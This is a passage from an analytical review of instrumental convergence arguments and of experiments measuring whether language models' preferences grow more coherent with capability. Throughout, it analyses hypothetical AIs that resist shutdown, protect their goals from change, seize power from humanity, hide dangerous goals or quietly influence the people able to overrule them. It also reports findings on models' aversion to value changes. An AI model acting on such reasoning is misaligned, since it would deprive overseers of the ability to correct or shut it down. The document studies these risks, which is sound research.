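The results are weaker than the claim that almost any goal favours gaining options, because an extra option doesn't always make a position more likely to be chosen. Suppose an agent chooses between two positions that offer lotteries over the sea, the town and home, and every lottery gives home a probability of 1/6. The first position offers one lottery, which gives the sea 1/2 and the town 1/3. The second offers two lotteries. One gives the sea 1/3 and the town 1/2, and the other gives the sea 1/6 and the town 2/3. The second position therefore has a copy of the first position's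 lottery with the sea and the town swapped, plus an extra lottery. But an agent that prefers the sea to the town will always choose the first position, and an agent that prefers the town will always choose the second. A random agent is equally likely to have either preference, so the extra lottery doesn't make the second position more likely to be chosen.

| Tarsney's result | When one position gives more power than another | How likely a random agent is to choose it |
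|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | It offers the same lotteries and more | More likely than not |
| Proposition 2 | Its lotteries extend beyond the other's in every direction | Certain |
| Proposition 3 | It offers the same lotteries and more, after relabelling | At least as likely as not |
| Proposition 4 | Its lotteries extend in every direction, after relabelling | More likely than not |

### Why no complete ranking works

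Many pairs of positions still don't fit any row of the table. Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of positions can predict the choices of random agents in general. That includes ranking them by a single score, such as the average, across possible events, of the highest probability that the agent could give to each.

His proof compares two kinds of power. Suppose there are four outcomes. With the first kind, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. With the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that is "easy to please" values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. An agent that is "hard to please" values one at 1 and the other three at 0. Their expected utilities are as follows.

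| What the agent can do | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 1/3 |
| Raise one outcome to 1/2 | 5/6 | 1/2 |

The first agent wants protection from the one bad outcome, and the second wants a better chance of the one good outcome. A population almost entirely of either kind can satisfy all three of Tarsney's conditions. So whichever position we rank higher, nearly every agent in some population chooses the other.

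The same difference affects the first example in this section, where nine outcomes required staying on and a 20% risk reduced the share of agents that would do so to 72%. Suppose instead that all the agents are easy to please, valuing nine of the ten ordinary outcomes at 1 and the other at 0. Shutdown is acceptable to 90% of them, so only 10% will risk staying on. If they are all hard to please, valuing only one outcome at 1, then 90% will stay on. To predict what an agent will do when seeking power is risky, we need to know something about the shape of its preferences, though not which outcomes it prefers.

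### Absolute power

The difficulty largely disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better than absolute power, whatever the agent's utility function. Both agents in the table would do at least as well with it as with either limited kind of power, although the easy-to-please agent would do no better than if it could only rule out its worst outcome. No real agent is likely to have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly with the available lotteries, so a position close to absolute power is almost as attractive.

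Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance of near-total power. It may be of little use in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest agent can't hope for anything close to that. Seeking power in such a world is risky and can mean giving up other things an agent might want, such as a quiet life.

He leaves the numbers to future research, but suggests independent, uniform utilities as one possible starting point. With that assumption, we can extend the first example. Suppose an agent can safely choose among *m* outcomes. If it tries to gain power, it succeeds with probability *q* and can then choose among *n* further outcomes as well, while failure is worth 0. The attempt is worthwhile if every safe outcome is worth less than *q* times the best of the new ones, which has a probability of

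*q*^*m* × *n* / (*n* + *m*).

The table shows the results when success would add 99 outcomes.

| Chance of success | Agents that try, with one safe outcome | Agents that try, with five safe outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 79% | 31% |
| 99% | 98% | 91% |

An agent with only one safe outcome has little to lose, so it will often gamble on gaining power. An agent with five safe outcomes probably already has a fairly good one, so even a modest risk deters most agents in that position. When success is almost certain, most agents try to gain power in both cases.

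Of the arguments so far, this one gives the clearest formal sense in which a prediction could become more reliable as AI grows more capable. As the number of additional outcomes grows, the share of possible goals for which seeking power is the best choice approaches 100%, because those outcomes are likely to include something better than the agent can already get. In the version without risk, the share of exceptions is 1/(*n* + 1), so cutting it to a tenth takes about ten times as many outcomes.

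The parameters that grow are the number of outcomes the agent can reach and its chance of gaining control over them. Greater capability can increase both, but the chance of gaining control also depends on how capable the agent's rivals and overseers are. If they improve as quickly as it does, the agent could become far more capable without coming any closer to absolute power, and the prediction that it will seek power might not become any more reliable.

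## Does usefulness for most goals tell us what a real AI will do?

The counting results describe shares of possible goals, but a forecaster wants to know how actual AI systems will behave. Thorstad argues that moving from one to the other takes more than the theorems provide. He separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

1. Usefulness: for a wide range of goals, power would make an agent more likely to achieve them.
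2. Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
3. Catastrophic pursuit: they would probably pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad compares power to money. He has many uses for money and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Very few people seek control of the whole world, and he thinks most would dislike having it.

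### Useful to have, costly to get

Something can be useful to an agent but not worth the effort of getting. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the example of becoming a billionaire. The money would help him, but he is unlikely to try for it because he values the time more and might fail anyway. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would face much smaller downsides. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so they are assuming they know what the agent wants. This is a good answer for downsides such as lost time. But the chance of failure doesn't depend on what the agent wants, and greater capability can reduce it.

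Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that whether an action promotes a goal always depends on which alternative we compare it with. Doing nothing is a natural choice of alternative, but it doesn't work in every case. Suppose a job applicant will get the job only by leaving the employer alone. Doing nothing is then the best way to get the job, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing would.

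For almost any goal, acquiring extreme resources is better than acquiring none, but an agent will rarely face only those two choices. The more worrying claim, that extreme resources are better than moderate ones, is false for many goals. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million. Someone who wants to be middle-class would fail by becoming too rich. An agent calculating the digits of pi could always use more resources, but Sharadin argues that trying to get an extreme amount may be riskier than trying to get a moderate one.

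An agent that maximises expected utility might still act for a tiny improvement. Suppose the shop is shut one day in a hundred, so that $1 gives a 99% chance of gum, and more money would guarantee it. If a failed attempt to get more money would leave the agent without gum, the attempt is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 99% of the time. A person wouldn't try, but a system that almost never failed might. Sharadin's objection is therefore weaker for very capable agents, unless the attempt would damage their other goals.

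### What random desires make likely

Gallow then supposes that we know nothing about a superintelligent agent's desires and treat them as randomly drawn. Each complete way the world could go gets a number for how well it satisfies the agent. These numbers are drawn independently, each from a distribution that is symmetric around the same average. The agent can also care about which action it took, so two actions never lead to exactly the same world. Gallow calls an action convergent if the agent has a better than 1/*n* chance of choosing it from *n* available actions.

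With only two actions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either. With more than two, Gallow finds three biases.

The first is towards leaving less to chance. An action's expected utility is an average over the worlds it might lead to, and in an average the high and low numbers partly cancel. If the numbers follow a normal distribution, the spread of an action's expected utility is proportional to

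√(Σ *p*²),

where *p* is the probability of each world. This equals 1 for an action with a certain result and 1/2 for an action with four equally likely results. An action with a wider spread is more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst. The bias can be modest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, the agent chooses them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of three actions always has at least a 25% chance.

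The agent also tends to keep its present desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that will make it take the first prize. Keeping them lets it choose the better of two outcomes, while changing them leads to only one. If the values it places on these three outcomes all come from the same distribution, it keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

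The remaining bias is towards keeping choices open, and it can be very strong. If the agent can take today's prize or wait for one of nine others, there is a 90% chance that it prefers a later one and waits. But Gallow points out that this differs from a bias towards survival. Suppose a safe option ends the game, while a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death, leads to the same choice again if the agent survives. More of the possible plans begin with roulette, so an agent that picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

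Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that catastrophe is the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence. Gallow thinks the three biases support this claim weakly at best. An action can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked to name a number up to a billion may be more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either. The biases also may not favour eliminating humanity. People's response to an attack would be hard to predict, so attacking might leave more to chance than cooperating would. A world without people might also give the agent fewer choices, because other agents often force it to make decisions.

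### A dispute about first moves

A commenter on Gallow's draft argued that comparing complete plans misses what instrumental convergence is about. Two plans can be equally likely to be the better one even if nearly all the best plans begin the same way. For example, if nine of ten plans begin by building a tool, and all ten are equally likely to be best, the agent builds the tool 90% of the time. The commenter proposed applying the 1/*n* test to the agent's first action instead of its whole plan.

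The commenter had first described a long task in which an agent can improve its technology early on and then use it to change the world more. Gallow replied that he wasn't confident what an agent with randomly drawn desires would favour in that case. More plans may start with a power-seeking step, but those plans may also leave more to chance.

The commenter then described a simpler case meant to avoid both of these biases. In each step, an agent can change numbers that describe the world by 0.01, or by 0.1 if it has already improved its technology. The improvement doesn't change how many actions are available. In five steps, the agent can move a number by 0.05 without the improvement, or by 0.4 with it, since improving takes one step. An agent that wants the number as high as possible and one that wants it as low as possible will both improve their technology first.

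The disagreement depends largely on whether an agent values similar worlds similarly. In Gallow's model, how much an agent likes a world where the number is 0.4 is independent of how much it likes one where the number is 0.39. If every first action leaves equally many plans open, and each plan leads with certainty to a result drawn from the same distribution, then every first action is equally likely to be best. Technology gains its advantage only when desires follow some pattern. Other commenters on the draft thought real desires would follow one. That seems right, and it makes the case for convergence stronger than Gallow's model suggests. But it is an assumption about what AI systems will want, and the case for instrumental convergence was supposed to need very few such assumptions.

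### Can an agent drop its goal without failing?

The case for keeping one's goals has a separate difficulty. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent can abandon a goal without being irrational about how to achieve its goals. Suppose Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever somebody offers it. She gives up the goal on Monday night, so when she refuses a slice on Tuesday, she isn't failing to achieve a goal she still has.

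In an online discussion of the article, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that she is irrational on the first day if she doesn't press it, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping the goal is a necessary means to getting one.

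The two sides judge the future differently. Suppose an agent makes ten paperclips a day and wants as many as possible. If it keeps this goal for two days, it makes 20 paperclips. If it switches overnight to wanting cakes, it makes ten paperclips and then ten cakes. If we judge both outcomes by the first day's goal, they are worth 20 and 10, so the agent should keep the goal. If we judge each day by the goal the agent has on that day, both outcomes are worth 20, so the agent has no reason to prefer either.

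Another participant pointed out that an agent of the second kind would want to switch immediately to a goal that was very easy to achieve. Humans mostly judge the future by their present goals, and this participant expected useful AI systems to do the same. Southan found that plausible. He also agreed that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and said the article didn't predict that AI systems would abandon their goals. He argued that we need some evidence about how an AI judges the future before we can predict that it will protect its goals. That evidence may be fairly easy to get for a system built to complete projects over many days.

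### Dreamland

Thorstad mainly objects to how Turner and colleagues' theorem counts outcomes. The theorem counts shutdown as a single state, so the states available to a running agent outnumber it. Thorstad replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave them.

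Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can settle in any of 3 places outside Dreamland or 30 inside it. If each place is equally likely to be its favourite, the agent enters Dreamland with probability 30/33, or about 91%. By the theorem's way of counting, teaching agents about Dreamland would make most of them safe.

A defender of the theorem could accept this result, but the danger would then have an easy solution. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another. If Dreamland counts as one place, the agent enters it only a quarter of the time. Thorstad sympathizes with this answer, but he points out that we can then no longer judge how attractive an option is by counting its states.

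The idea that Dreamland would solve the problem isn't very convincing, because a real Dreamland would run on a computer that somebody could switch off. An agent that wanted to stay there might have a reason to protect the computer. The model rules this out only by assuming that nothing inside Dreamland can affect the outside world.

Thorstad's point about counting is stronger. One reply is that the states available to a running AI differ in ways that matter for many goals, such as how much of something exists, while sheep-counting states don't. This restores the argument that an AI would avoid shutdown, but it relies on a judgement about which goals are likely.

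### Permuted goals and the actual goal

Turner and colleagues count the ways of reassigning a goal's values to different states. Thorstad objects that these reassigned goals have no influence on the agent, which acts on the values it actually has. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. Most ways of shuffling these values would make it avoid shutdown, but with its actual values it prefers to shut down.

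The count matters if the agent could easily have ended up with one of the other goals. Thorstad doubts that this is generally true. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we swapped these values, he would rob her. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 reduces the share of ways of assigning the values to the options in which helping is best from a half to a quarter. But adding these options doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

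This objection is convincing for a person whose upbringing gave them decent values. For an AI, whether it works depends on how closely training controls the system's goals. As one reader of Gallow's draft argued, the only non-arbitrary way to weight goals is by how likely the actual training process is to produce them. Neither Gallow's independent draws nor Turner and colleagues' equal counting of permutations was designed to measure that likelihood.

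Thorstad discusses experiments in which training produced the wrong goal. An agent trained to open chests with keys also came to value collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them down as fast as possible, and in new environments it destroyed the forest. These cases show that good performance in training does not always fully determine an agent's goals. But the goals that emerged were closely related to the intended ones, unlike goals drawn at random.

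### Optimal agents and trained agents

Turner's first theorem describes optimal policies. In a later paper, Turner and Tadepalli cautioned that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Training changes a system in response to the situations it meets, so it can produce habits that work well in those situations and badly elsewhere. Turner and Tadepalli's results for other kinds of decision-maker don't require optimality, but they still rely on counting permutations.

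Krakovna and Kramar narrow the gap in their result about shutdown by drawing the agent's random goal only from goals that fit its training. Suppose we can tell from training how much an agent values ten states, but not how much it values ten others. The possible goals agree about the first ten but can rank the other ten in any order, so a permutation argument can still apply to those other ten.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) notes that this replaces one idealisation with another. The agent no longer has to be optimal for its training reward, but it does have to acquire a goal that fits its training and reason about how to achieve it. The key-collecting agent shows why it also matters how random goals are chosen. Its training never separated keys from chests, so both goals remained possible, but that training gave little support to thousands of unrelated goals.

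Thorstad expects the range of errors to narrow as systems train on more varied situations. Such training should help in situations similar to those it covers, but it may help less when an AI has an opportunity that no training environment can safely include, such as a real chance to take control of the computers it runs on.

### How far would an AI go?

Even an AI that seeks some power might stop well short of catastrophe. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open, and only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense. They define power as the average ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save whales could seek power too. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem covers taking resources from people, but only if the agent cares little enough about what happens to them.

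Thorstad argues that an AI's goals would have to be badly wrong for it to threaten humanity. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, meaning its goals differed from what people want, but it wouldn't be a threat. To be one, it would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or value something else so much that the gains outweighed that harm.

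Greater capability can make that second fault more dangerous. Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 100 and values each factory it builds at 1. It wouldn't take power to build 50 more factories, but it would to build 1,000 more. If the total value it places on factories levels off at 80, however, it wouldn't take power no matter how many it could build. Thorstad's scruples about robbing a bank are therefore a better model for an AI when the total value it places on its other goals is limited.

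Thorstad thinks faults this severe are unlikely in systems that understand moral instructions. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about the behaviour of a powerful AI, because a system can know what people consider right without being motivated to do it. Thorstad acknowledges that a system with dangerous goals would have a reason to hide them.

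Clark describes a way to gain power that concern for human welfare wouldn't clearly prevent. An AI could influence the few people able to overrule it, making them less likely to do so, without physically harming anyone. It has this incentive only if it treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people. An AI that was uncertain about its goal might prefer to let them intervene. Clark also concedes that knowing an incentive's direction but not its size isn't enough for a prediction.

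### Which objections weaken with capability?

Better planning should narrow the gap between trained agents and optimal ones. It also makes attempts to gain power less likely to fail, at least when rivals and overseers don't improve as quickly, which weakens the objections that seeking power uses up resources and is risky. But better planning doesn't make an agent's goals random, and it doesn't determine whether the agent judges the future by its present goal or distinguishes between two sheep-counting states.

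A rough calculation separates these effects. Let *g* be the chance that training leaves an AI with an effectively random goal, and assume that otherwise it accepts shutdown. Let *a* be the chance that it recognises and does what its goal favours. If staying on gives it *n* equally promising alternatives to shutdown, without added risk, the probability that it resists is

*g* × *a* × *n* / (*n* + 1).

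Suppose *g* is 5%. If *a* is 50% and there are nine alternatives (*n* = 9), the probability is about 2.3%. If greater capability raises *a* to 99% and *n* to 99, the probability rises to 4.9%. Further improvements in planning or options cannot raise it above 5% unless *g* also changes.

It is unclear whether *g* will rise or fall. Thorstad's argument suggests it will fall, because more capable systems understand instructions better and train on a wider range of situations. But their new abilities give them opportunities that their training never covered, and developers may find it harder to notice a mistaken goal in a system that can hide it.

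## Do larger language models have more coherent preferences?

In the essay criticising strong coherence, DragonGod called for demonstrations that AI systems become more coherent as they scale up. Developers release language models in many sizes, so researchers can test this by giving small and large models the same choices and measuring how well a utility function fits each model's answers.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

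In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed pairs of outcomes to 18 open and 5 proprietary models and asked each model which it would prefer, "A" or "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models favour one letter.

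Repeated answers can differ, so the researchers fitted a random-utility model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below *z*. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1, a horse has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The bracket equals 1, so the model should choose the kayak 84% of the time. If both variances were 2, the bracket would equal 0.5 and the figure would fall to 69%.

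A computer adjusts the means and variances until the formula matches the answers as closely as possible. The researchers then test the fitted formula on choices they left out. Circular preferences fit badly, because no set of means can reproduce them.

### What changed with benchmark score

Mazeika and colleagues measured capability by a model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Models with higher scores answered more decisively, and the fitted utilities predicted more of their remaining choices. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, and in the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle.

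A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle in 25% of such sets. A model with a perfectly consistent ranking that followed it in 90% of its answers would produce cycles in 9% of them, and one that followed it in 99% would do so in about 1%. The fall in cycles could therefore mean that larger models have more consistent rankings, or only that they follow their rankings more often.

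The results for lotteries are closer to what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem describes. The researchers compared the utility a model gave to a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, with the average utility of its possible results. The difference shrank as MMLU scores rose. The same trend appeared, with a correlation of −0.68, when the model had to supply the probabilities itself. For example, the value of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election should depend on which candidates are likely to win. The fitting method doesn't guarantee this agreement, because it bases the spacing between utilities on how much the model's answers vary, not on choices between gambles.

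Larger models also valued some situations more consistently as means to an end. In 20 small scenarios, each with two starting points and two possible endings, the value they gave to a starting point more closely matched the value they gave to the endings it was likely to lead to. The match was much worse when the probabilities were unrealistic, for example when hard work reduced the chance of a promotion.

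Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so 36.6% of the time.

One trend in the same study is harder to reconcile with growing coherence. The researchers offered models $1,000 now or a different sum up to 60 months later. Larger models' answers better fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of money falls quickly over the first few months of delay and more slowly after that. Suppose an agent values a sum *t* months away at 1/(1 + 0.1*t*) of its full value. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in three months, which is worth $923 to it. But it prefers $1,200 in 15 months, worth $480, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. If it keeps discounting in the same way, it will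 prefer the $1,000 a year later, and a trader could charge it for switching plans both times, as with the Allais switch. An agent that discounted by the same fraction every month would never reverse its choice like this. The experiment didn't follow the models' choices over time, so it doesn't show that they would pay for the reversal.

### Power and changes to a model's values

Mazeika and colleagues scored the outcomes by how much power each would give an AI, and separated coercive power, which relies on physical force, from other kinds. They then correlated these scores with each model's utilities to measure its preference for power. Preference for non-coercive power was moderate and did not rise or fall with MMLU score. Preference for coercive power generally fell as MMLU score rose, and was strongly negative in most of the larger models, though not in a few models with high scores.

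If more capable models increasingly valued power as a means to other things, we might expect them to rate non-coercive power more highly. They didn't, which is modest evidence against such a trend. But rating a described outcome highly is different from seeking power when an opportunity arises, so power-seeking behaviour needs to be tested separately.

The result on changing a model's values fits the predictions of Omohundro and Bostrom better. Mazeika and colleagues described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models were more averse to these futures when the original preference was strong. They caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. Larger models could be more averse partly because they understand the outcomes better. A model that understands why an asteroid impact is bad might also understand why a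 future version of itself that welcomed one would be bad, without having any general drive to protect its goals.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argued in *Incoherent Values?* that a utility function that fits a fixed set of choices might not extend to new ones. A model that prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. They tested this with ladders, each made up of seven statements that differ in one feature. For example, a ladder about receiving a generator could run from a very poor generator to an excellent one.

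The middle statement of each ladder came from Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote three worse and three better versions of it, and people revised some of them. The researchers then used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to check that each ladder was clearly ordered from worst to best, and kept 100 of the 146 ladders. They compared every statement in a ladder with 30 fixed statements from outside it, running 20 trials for each pair, 10 with the statements in each order.

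Each comparison statement gives a curve of seven win rates. The main measure, strict monotonicity, is the share of curves that never fall as the outcome improves. A curve of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 45%, 75% and 90% fails because it drops from 50% to 45%, although changing one answer out of 20 would fix it.

Ajayi and colleagues tested ten models in 16 configurations, some of which let the model reason through the question in text before answering. Strict monotonicity averaged 59.5% in their results table, though a caption gives 58.1%. In OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the middle model did best both with and without reasoning.

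| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (standard) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly above the standard GPT-5.4 with it. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, at 80.1%.

When the models directly compared two versions of an outcome from the same ladder, they chose the better one about 97% of the time. The standard GPT-5.4 without reasoning did so 99% of the time, yet more than half its curves against outside statements fell at some point. Its answers could therefore form a cycle, in which it chooses A over B, an improved A over A, and B over the improved A.

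### Why the two studies differ

Strict monotonicity is a demanding standard because a curve can fail at any of six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of a fall, only 61% of curves (0.92⁶) would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also used a looser measure, which scored how closely each curve matched the nearest one that moved in a single direction. The average was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match, although a steadily falling curve would score as well as a rising one. For about 95% of ladders, knowing the step also helped to predict choices that the researchers had left out of the fit. The models therefore respond to improvements in an outcome, but not reliably to every small one.

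High strict monotonicity doesn't always indicate well-ordered preferences, either. A model that rejects all seven versions in favour of the comparison statement produces a flat curve, which passes the strict monotonicity test. Opus 4.6 had notably flat average curves. With reasoning, it had the highest strict monotonicity of any configuration but the lowest share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend, 58%. Reasoning also raised the standard GPT-5.4's strict monotonicity but cut its share of clear upward trends from 77% to 66%. Some of the apparent gain from reasoning may therefore come from more one-sided answers.

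The studies also test different kinds of prediction. Mazeika and colleagues test their predictions on new pairings of outcomes whose utilities they have already estimated. Ajayi and colleagues change the outcomes themselves, which is closer to what a forecaster has to do when an AI faces an untested situation.

Size is also a less useful measure of capability than it once was. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, a process called distillation, so a small model can be more capable than its size suggests. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation itself makes preferences more coherent, which might explain the result for GPT-5.4 Mini. They didn't test this, and three models from one family are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

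Both sets of results would make sense if coherence rose quickly among weak models and then levelled off. Mazeika and colleagues tested models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the utility fit with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fit, and every model scored between 93% and 96%. Qwen3.5 9B, with nine billion parameters, slightly outscored the much larger DeepSeek V3.2. Scores this high leave little room for improvement with scale on this test, though many of the outcomes were numbers of lives saved, which may have made them easier to rank consistently.

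Other comparisons of old and new models give mixed results. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a review, describes a study in which smaller and older models had less consistent preferences in everyday dilemmas, such as whether to wait longer for a discount. In *Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025), eight models played a game in which they could choose one, two or three points. In most versions, choosing three points also brought a threat, such as shutdown or reduced computing power, whose severity ranged from 0 to 10. Severity did not significantly affect the choices of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in any of six scenarios, but it affected those of its successor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in all six. OpenAI's models showed the reverse pattern, with GPT-4o responding to severity in all six scenarios and the newer GPT-5 in only three.

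Mikaelson and colleagues counted only 5 of the 48 combinations of model and scenario as coherent, and found no trade-off in 26. The count of 5 probably understates coherence, because a model that takes three points whatever the threat fits a utility function that depends only on points. Such a model fails Mikaelson and colleagues' test but would pass Ajayi and colleagues' test, so neither score alone is enough to determine whether a model's choices fit a utility function.

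### Indifference and gaps

Another difficulty is that forced choices require an answer even from a model that has no preference. Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, and it answered "A" whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when it was $1,000. They interpret the constant "A" as a way of expressing indifference. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into a 50% preference, which made the utilities fit much better across a range of models.

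The answers could also come from a preferential gap, like the one between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album. If GPT-4o were indifferent at $3,000, it should take the money at $3,100, but with a gap it might keep answering "A". Averaging over both orders gives 50% whether the model is indifferent or has a gap. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisive answers as a sign of completeness, although completeness also allows exact indifference.

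Gaps might also explain some of the dips in Ajayi and colleagues' curves. An agent with no preference between B and any version of A could choose A over B, then B over a better version of A, without having circular preferences. No utility function would fit those choices, but the agent could still avoid dominated strategies by following Thornley's rule.

A model's apparent preferences can disappear when it is allowed to give a neutral answer. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o, when forced to choose, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others on a four-point scale without a neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models,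 which gave neutral answers to between 48% and 100% of questions about their stated preferences.

A model that values lives unequally may still give a neutral answer because it has learned that this is the acceptable thing to say. Mazeika and colleagues note that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly. Still, a forecaster who saw only the forced choices would wrongly predict what GPT-4o does when it can decline to choose.

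Changes in the wording or format of questions matter less in some tests than in others. Mazeika and colleagues translated their questions into other languages, added typing errors, rephrased them and replaced "A" and "B" with other labels. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed highly correlated across these changes. Khan and colleagues reversed the order of answers in opinion surveys and varied whether models replied with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly found that no single stable utility could reproduce the numerical judgements six models made about flights, apartments and hotels on a user's behalf. The judgements disagreed most across different types of question.

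Some models also fail at simpler choices. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), most of the models tested rejected or undervalued an option that was strictly better than the alternative and had no downside. A model might respond as if there were a catch, as a person might, but if the description is taken as true, rejecting the better option is a dominated choice.

### Do stated preferences guide actions?

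A coherent ranking helps predict an AI's behaviour only if it affects what the AI does. Zhou and Ackerman tested this by asking their seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and to translate Chinese text. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the prompt and low in the other. AI judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promised outcome.

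The work written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that had a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. A larger gap in utility didn't change this, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the work. But when the researchers urged a model to try hard, its work won 76.8% of the time, so the models had room to improve and the judges could detect improvement. Harmful outcomes lowered the quality of the work, which won 40.5% of comparisons with work written for no stated outcome.

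This is good evidence that the rankings don't work as general incentives in these models, though Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the latest frontier systems. Preferences may matter more when a model is choosing what to recommend. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and their patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

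Coherence arguments depend on a system acting on its preference ranking. If the ranking never affects what the system does, circular preferences do it no harm, and even a coherent ranking gives it no reason to gather resources.

### What could be causing the trend

The best-supported finding is that a utility function fits models' stated preferences better as the models improve from very weak to moderately capable. Among stronger models, whether coherence rises or falls with capability depends on how it is measured. Ajayi and colleagues could compare the effects of reasoning and size in only one model family, where reasoning made more difference.

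Losses from incoherence, the cause that Yudkowsky and Omohundro described, probably don't explain the trend. None of these experiments made a model lose anything through incoherence, and nobody has shown that such losses during training produced the trend. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the utilities of different models became more alike as MMLU scores rose. They suspect that the models learn similar values from overlapping training text. A model could become more coherent just by learning more accurately from that text which outcomes people tend to prefer.

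If so, coherence might stay low wherever people disagree. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that such disagreement could explain the low scores on religion and personal freedom, where strict monotonicity averaged around 40%. For outcomes about life and species, it averaged 68% without reasoning and 89% with it. But the comparison uses only one ladder about religion, three about personal freedom and four about life and species. A better test of Yudkowsky's argument would be to train two copies of a model on the same text, then give only one of them tasks in which circular trades lose reward.

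## Do more capable models act more consistently on long tasks?

A model with a consistent ranking of outcomes may still act erratically. Given the same request twice, it might repair a program on one attempt and break it on the next. A system that goes wrong in a different way each time isn't steering towards any particular outcome, so such failures matter for predicting goal-directed behaviour. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures what share of language models' errors are erratic, and how that share changes as models grow and tasks get longer.

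### Splitting error into bias and variance

Suppose an archer aims at the point 0 on a line and shoots twice. If the arrows land at 3 and 5, they average 4, so the archer has a steady tendency to miss to one side. Statisticians call this bias. If the arrows land at −3 and 5, they average 1, which is close to the target, but they are far apart. This scatter is variance. With squared distances, the two parts add up exactly:

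error = bias² + variance.

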